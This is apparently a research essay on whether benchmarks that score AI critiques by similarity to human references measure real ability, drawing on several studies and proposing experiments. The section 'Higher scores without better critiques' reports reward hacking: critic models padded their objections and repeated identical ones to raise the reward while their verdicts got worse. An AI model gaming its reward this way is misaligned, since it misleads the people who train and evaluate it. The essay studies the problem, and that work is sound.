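They also acknowledge that a pair of responses may have several valid reasons for the same verdict, and that strict matching could penalize those missing from the reference. They consider this mostly a theoretical problem because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro rarely miss the decisive points. Strong models may agree because the reasons are objective, or because the models resemble each other, as the AI reviewers of the *Nature* papers did. All four models in the table failed to match the reference more often on HelpSteer3, where people supplied the content, than on the two collections where Gemini-3-Pro wrote the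 reasons. Shared habits among models would produce this pattern, but the collections differ in other ways too, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Rated best, matched least

Scientists rated the objections directly in the *Nature* study, so we can compare quality with agreement. They judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's objections correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Kim and colleagues report a p-value of 0.009 for this difference. But on PeerReview Bench, the same model recovered only 32.28% of the validated human objections.

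The scientists rated Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro lower than the third model, but both had higher recall. Ranking the three models by recall would therefore put the scientists' top-rated model last.

This isn't a contradiction, since the ratings measure how good a critic's objections are and recall measures how many listed ones it finds. A selective critic can do well on the first and badly on the second. The limit of five objections also keeps recall low. Nor do people do much better, since a second human reviewer raises only about a quarter of the first one's objections. (The human figure covers one reviewer's full list, whereas PeerReview Bench pools the validated objections of several, so it isn't an exact baseline for GPT-5.2.)

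For long papers, then, low recall is weak evidence that a critic lacks ability, but high recall may still be good evidence of ability, because a critic can't often match validated objections by accident.

### A recall of 0.4 with nothing to compare it to

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* tested 19 models with MetaJudge, and the best matched about 40% of the human checklists. The paper concludes that models have a lot of room to improve and aren't yet reliable substitutes for human evaluators.

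That conclusion needs a second-human baseline, which is the score another competent person's critique gets against the same reference. If that person would match 80% of the checklist, the best models are far behind people, but at 35%, the best models already predict the checklist better than a person does.

Two cases printed in the paper suggest that the baseline may be low. In one, a user asked in which season of the TV series *Continuum* people have their minds wiped for not paying taxes. One response added irrelevant information about a character's father, and the other invented a plot about debt collection. The checklist has four objections. According to the printed comments, the first evaluator raised two of them and the other two evaluators raised one each, with no overlap. So the evaluators' own comments cover 50%, 25% and 25% of a list they wrote together.

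In the case about Margaret Thatcher and hypnosis, the second evaluator's comments cover two of the three objections, and the other two evaluators' cover at most one each. Someone whose comments weren't used to make the list would presumably do worse. Two cases can't establish a baseline, especially since the paper shortens the comments and the evaluators, unlike the models, weren't asked to give five reasons. But they show how a person could easily score below 0.4 against a list merged from three people's remarks.

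Differences in recall between models are more informative than a model's absolute recall. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's recall was almost 50% lower. In the case about advertising slogans, the difference is hard to attribute to taste, because o3 checked the length limit and o3-mini relied on a heading. If many of the missed objections are like this one, the gap in recall mostly reflects a difference in ability.

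### The test on 49 critiques

The most direct evidence that similarity to a human critique indicates quality comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested two model graders on 49 critiques. They labelled a critique as correct if it accurately identified issues in the responses. When the graders used F1 on core objections instead of judging without a reference, accuracy rose from 73.47% to 91.84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 48.98% to 85.71% for GPT-5 mini.

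The grader measured similarity using only the two critiques. It counted the core objections in each, meaning those strong enough to justify the verdict on their own. Two objections matched if they made the same point about the same response and took the same side. If the human critique identified a fatal error, the grader ignored everything else in that critique.

The difference is probably real, even with so few cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 13 mistakes without the human critique and 4 with it. Two equally good methods would differ this much about 0.4% to 5% of the time, depending on how many of these mistakes were on the same critiques. The gap for GPT-5 mini is twice as large.

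Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 49 critiques were correct, though, so we can't tell how well a grader would score by giving every critique the same verdict. Without a reference, GPT-4o mini agreed with only 13 of the labels, possibly because it approved every critique and only 13 were correct. If so, a grader that rejected every critique would have agreed with 36 labels, as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro did without a reference. This is a guess that the actual number of correct critiques would settle.

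More importantly, the paper doesn't state whether the labellers could see the human critique. Each of the 49 records contained it, so they may well have read it. Someone who has just read that a response minimizes a friend's pain is likely to mark down a critique that complains about something else. The labels would then already reflect agreement with the human, so we would expect a measure of agreement to predict them. If the labellers didn't see the human critique, the result is good evidence that the score measures critique ability.

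A correct critique that differs from the human one would count as a mistake for the similarity measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only four mistakes of any kind, so at most four of the 49 critiques were correct but raised different core objections. This is believable for short responses, since one or two faults often decide which is better, and the rule about fatal errors reduces some cases to checking whether the critic found a known error. But in the *Nature* data, about a fifth of AI reviewers' objections were correct and had no human counterpart. Either these short responses have few alternative objections, or the labellers treated different objections as wrong.

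The fatal-error rule can also penalize a critic that finds the error. If the critic lists the error and two other core objections, F1 is 2 / (1 + 3), or 0.5, just below the cut-off that Wang and colleagues use in training. A critique that lists only the error scores 1.

### How many right verdicts rest on bad reasons?

This matters for Wang and colleagues' claim that 20% to 30% of reward models' correct verdicts come with flawed critiques, because they measured flaws by disagreement with the human critique. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, they estimated 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and 44.24% for RM-R1, a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

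If the grader made mistakes as often here as on the 49 critiques (about 8%), and they all went in the same direction, the true figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be as low as 18% or as high as 34%. The definition creates more uncertainty than grader error does. Lai and colleagues measured much the same thing for the same model on HelpSteer3 and got 12.4%, less than half the figure here. They used a different grader, a reference that merged the comments, and a prompt that asked only whether the critique captured the decisive factors.

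*EnGRICH* reports an even odder result. It measures agreement between a trained reward model's critiques and human ones in two ways, both graded by GPT-5.5. By the first measure, only 17.14% of the model's right verdicts had unreliable critiques, meaning that F1 on core arguments was 0.5 or less. The other 83% scored above 0.5, so the average F1 must be above 0.41. By the second measure, the average F1 was 0.19. The two measures use somewhat different sets of cases, but this can hardly explain the gap. They presumably differ in which objections they count. The same critiques can therefore look quite similar to human ones or very different, depending on the formula.

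Wang and colleagues contrast their figures with those for maths, where right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. They attribute the difference to how much easier it is to guess one of two answers, which is surely part of the explanation. But some of the difference may arise because the maths check compared solutions with a correct solution, while the critique check compared critiques with people's opinions.

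Lucky verdicts may still be common, because the students who read critiques of maths solutions found many of them without using similarity to human critiques. But the 20% to 30% figure depends on how much a sound critique may differ from a human one.

### A similar ranking with different annotators

If a score measured agreement with particular people, replacing those people should change the ranking of the critics. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* comes close to testing this. It ranks several models on HelpSteer3-Atomic and on CW-Atomic, which covers creative writing and has different annotators. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.85.

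This is good evidence that critics don't do well just by resembling one group of annotators, because the ranking held up when the annotators, the subject and the model that merged the comments all changed. But critics could still do well by agreeing with human evaluators in general. Both groups were people comparing two texts, and people may share habits that have little to do with how serious a flaw is. A model that imitates the typical human evaluator would do well with both groups. The models also differed a lot in strength, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

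The change of annotators makes the overall result impressive, but it also makes the exceptions hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rose to first place in creative writing. The paper plausibly attributes this to the model's known strength in that field, but its critiques may simply have matched the new annotators' preferences more closely.

A training result from the same paper is less favourable to the ability reading. Rewarding a model for matching HelpSteer3's human reasons raised its recall from 25.1% to 37.2% on HelpSteer3-Atomic, but only from 23.9% to 25.3% on CW-Atomic, so most of what it learned was specific to the subject or to the annotators. The transfer looks better when the model is compared with one rewarded only for right verdicts, whose recall fell on both tests. The model trained on human reasons led that one by 16.1 points on HelpSteer3-Atomic and 8.5 on CW-Atomic,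 so about half of its advantage carried over to CW-Atomic.

### Rewarding agreement in training

If similarity to a reference reflected only shared habits, training a model to increase it should make the model more like the annotators and improve little else. Four teams have trained reward models this way. Each compared a version rewarded only for picking the right response with a version also rewarded for giving reasons like those in the reference. The table shows the average share of right picks. Each team used its own benchmarks, so only figures within a row are comparable.

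| Study | Model | Rewarded for the verdict | Rewarded for verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 76.4% | 78.0% |
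| *EnGRICH* | Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 70.3% |

For their 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8%, but their seven published results average 63.4%, which reduces the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9. *EnGRICH* also uses the checklist to help the model revise failed attempts. Without the reward for reasons, Gemma3-12B averages 68.2%, so this reward accounts for about 2 points of the 2.9-point gain.

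All the gains are positive, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *EnGRICH* reran the method of Wang and colleagues on its own data and, compared with rewarding the verdict alone, gained 0.3 points with Qwen3-4B and lost 0.2 with Gemma3-12B. A method that rewards consistency with human reasons, apparently the one from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did slightly worse than rewarding the verdict alone on both models. But it could use only the 12,000 training pairs with human critiques, while the others used 60,000. *EnGRICH* also had less reason to tune these methods than its own.

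### What better verdicts show

Many of these benchmarks count a pick as right if it matches human preferences. HelpSteer3 uses the majority view of its annotators, and LitBench, a creative writing benchmark, uses upvotes. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also uses a training prompt that instructs the model to predict which response human expert annotators will favour. A model trained on such annotators' reasons could become better at predicting their preferences without becoming better at finding flaws. A gain on these benchmarks alone therefore can't show whether the model has become better at finding flaws or only at predicting preferences.

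Gains on tasks with checkable answers are harder to explain by agreement with the reference's author. On JudgeBench, whose labels are based on verifiable correctness, rewarding human-like reasons raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for Qwen3-14B and from 75.7% to 82.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the reward for reasons helped most on RewardBench 2 (3.2 points), where some labels are based on verifiable correctness, and least on LitBench (0.4 points). The opposite pattern would have been more likely if the model had mainly learned people's tastes.

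Wang and colleagues also tested the critiques themselves. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise responses and told it to make only the changes in each critique. In a coding test, 87.2% of programs passed with critiques from the model they had rewarded for human-like reasons, compared with 82.3% with critiques from the other model. In maths, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%. The gains are small, but they come from using the critiques, and the revisions were scored with tests or answer keys.

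Lai and colleagues also used their reward models to train another model, Qwen3-8B. They report results on eight benchmarks, five of which have checkable answers. On those five, Qwen3-8B scored higher on average when the reward model had learned to match reasons than when it had been trained only on verdicts, by 1.7 points with the smaller reward models and 1.2 points with the larger ones. Most of the overall improvement came from benchmarks where a language model judges open-ended answers.

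They also compared how well measures of a reward model predicted the quality of the model it trained. The share of cases in which both the verdict and the reasons matched the reference had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained model's performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for verdict accuracy alone. This large difference comes from only a handful of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to match the same kind of reference.

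Most of their training pairs had no human comments, so Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reasons. Rewarding agreement with this much stronger model still helped, so rewarding agreement can teach ability when the reference's author knows more than the critic. But agreement may not measure ability in a critic that knows as much as the author or more. A benchmark also has to rank particular critics correctly, while a reward only has to favor better critiques on average.

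### Higher scores without better critiques

Training also shows that a score can rise without an improvement in ability, because a model trained to raise the score finds ways to do so that an ordinary critic wouldn't use. When Wang and colleagues first tried rewarding recall, the model learned to write too many objections, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell.

They switched to F1, which should discourage padding, and added a second model that learned to predict the similarity score for pairs without a human critique. This worked for a while. Later in training, the critiques became extremely long, the reward for reasons kept rising, and the verdicts got worse. The model writing the critiques had learned to repeat identical objections. Under the F1 formula, repetition shouldn't raise the reward, since each listed objection can match only one copy and the extra copies lower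 precision. The grader or the second model must have given credit that the formula doesn't allow. Wang and colleagues then instructed the grader to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a zero.

Rewarding reasons regardless of the verdict also failed. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a model trained this way gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Both papers therefore give credit for reasons only if the verdict is right. This ties the score to something outside the reference, which a benchmark that scores only the text of a critique can't do.

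Some changes are harder to classify as better critique ability or closer agreement with the reference's author. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used DeepSeek-R1 to sort the faults in the models' reasons. Before training, 17.76% of the reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. Rewarding only the verdict raised this to 61.97%, while also rewarding human-like reasons reduced it to 0.05%. The model trained with both rewards probably gives more useful reasons, but it may partly have learned that praise rarely matches a checklist item, because the checklists contain only problems.

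A benchmark score is more likely to reflect agreement with the reference's author when developers train a critic on critiques by the annotators who wrote the references, or by the model that drafted them. Even without training on the test cases, the critic can learn what those authors usually mention and how they phrase it. A score that measured ability fairly well among critics without this training would then measure it less well.

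### Experiments that would separate the two readings

The simplest experiment is to score a second expert against the first. HelpSteer3 already has comments from several evaluators on each pair. Researchers could hold back one evaluator's comments, make the checklist from the others, and score both the held-back comments and the models' critiques against it, repeating this for each evaluator. A fair comparison would need new evaluators who give five reasons, as the models do. The human score would show whether a recall of 0.4 is low, but it would not be an upper limit. A model that beat it would only have shown that it predicts the other evaluators' comments better than a colleague does.

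In a second experiment, two experts, or two groups, would each write references for the same responses, and the same critics would get a score against each set. MetaJudge's correlation of 0.85 can't isolate the effect of the annotators because the subject changed with them. If the critics' ranking stayed the same when only the references' authors changed, ability would be the better explanation. The critics should include several of similar strength.

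Researchers could measure how much a model gains from resembling the reference's drafter by having two model families draft references for the same responses and using a grader from a third family. The table shows invented scores on CriticEval's scale.

| Critic | References drafted by family A | References drafted by family B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from family A | 7.8 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
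| Model from family B | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

Here, model A scores 1.2 points higher on average, which can't come from resembling one drafter, because each model gets one set of references from its own family. The advantage of having a relative as drafter is:

((7.8 − 7.2) + (6.6 − 6.0)) / 2 = 0.6

The gap would have been 1.8 points with only A's references and 0.6 with only B's, instead of 1.2. Applying this design to CriticEval would show how much drafting the references raised GPT-4-turbo's score of 7.84. Repeating it with graders from families A and B would also show whether graders favour models from their own family.

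The most informative experiment would test critics on flaws that the reference omits. Researchers could plant known errors in a set of responses and ask experts to write references without telling them about the errors. The experts would find some and miss others. If critics who score high against these references are also better than low scorers at finding the missed errors, the score reflects an ability to find flaws beyond those the experts noticed. If high scorers find the listed errors but do no better than low scorers on the missed ones, the score mainly reflects agreement with the experts.

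The errors missing from the list have to be ones the authors overlooked. Removing errors at random from a finished list wouldn't work, because the removed errors would be just as noticeable to the authors as the ones that stayed.

Planted errors may be easier or stranger than natural ones. A more natural test could use CR-Bench-v2, which records defects that the original code reviewers missed. The reviewers' comments on the same code changes could serve as the reference, and the missed defects as the flaws it omits. Each critic would then have two scores, its recall of the reviewers' comments and the share of missed defects it finds.
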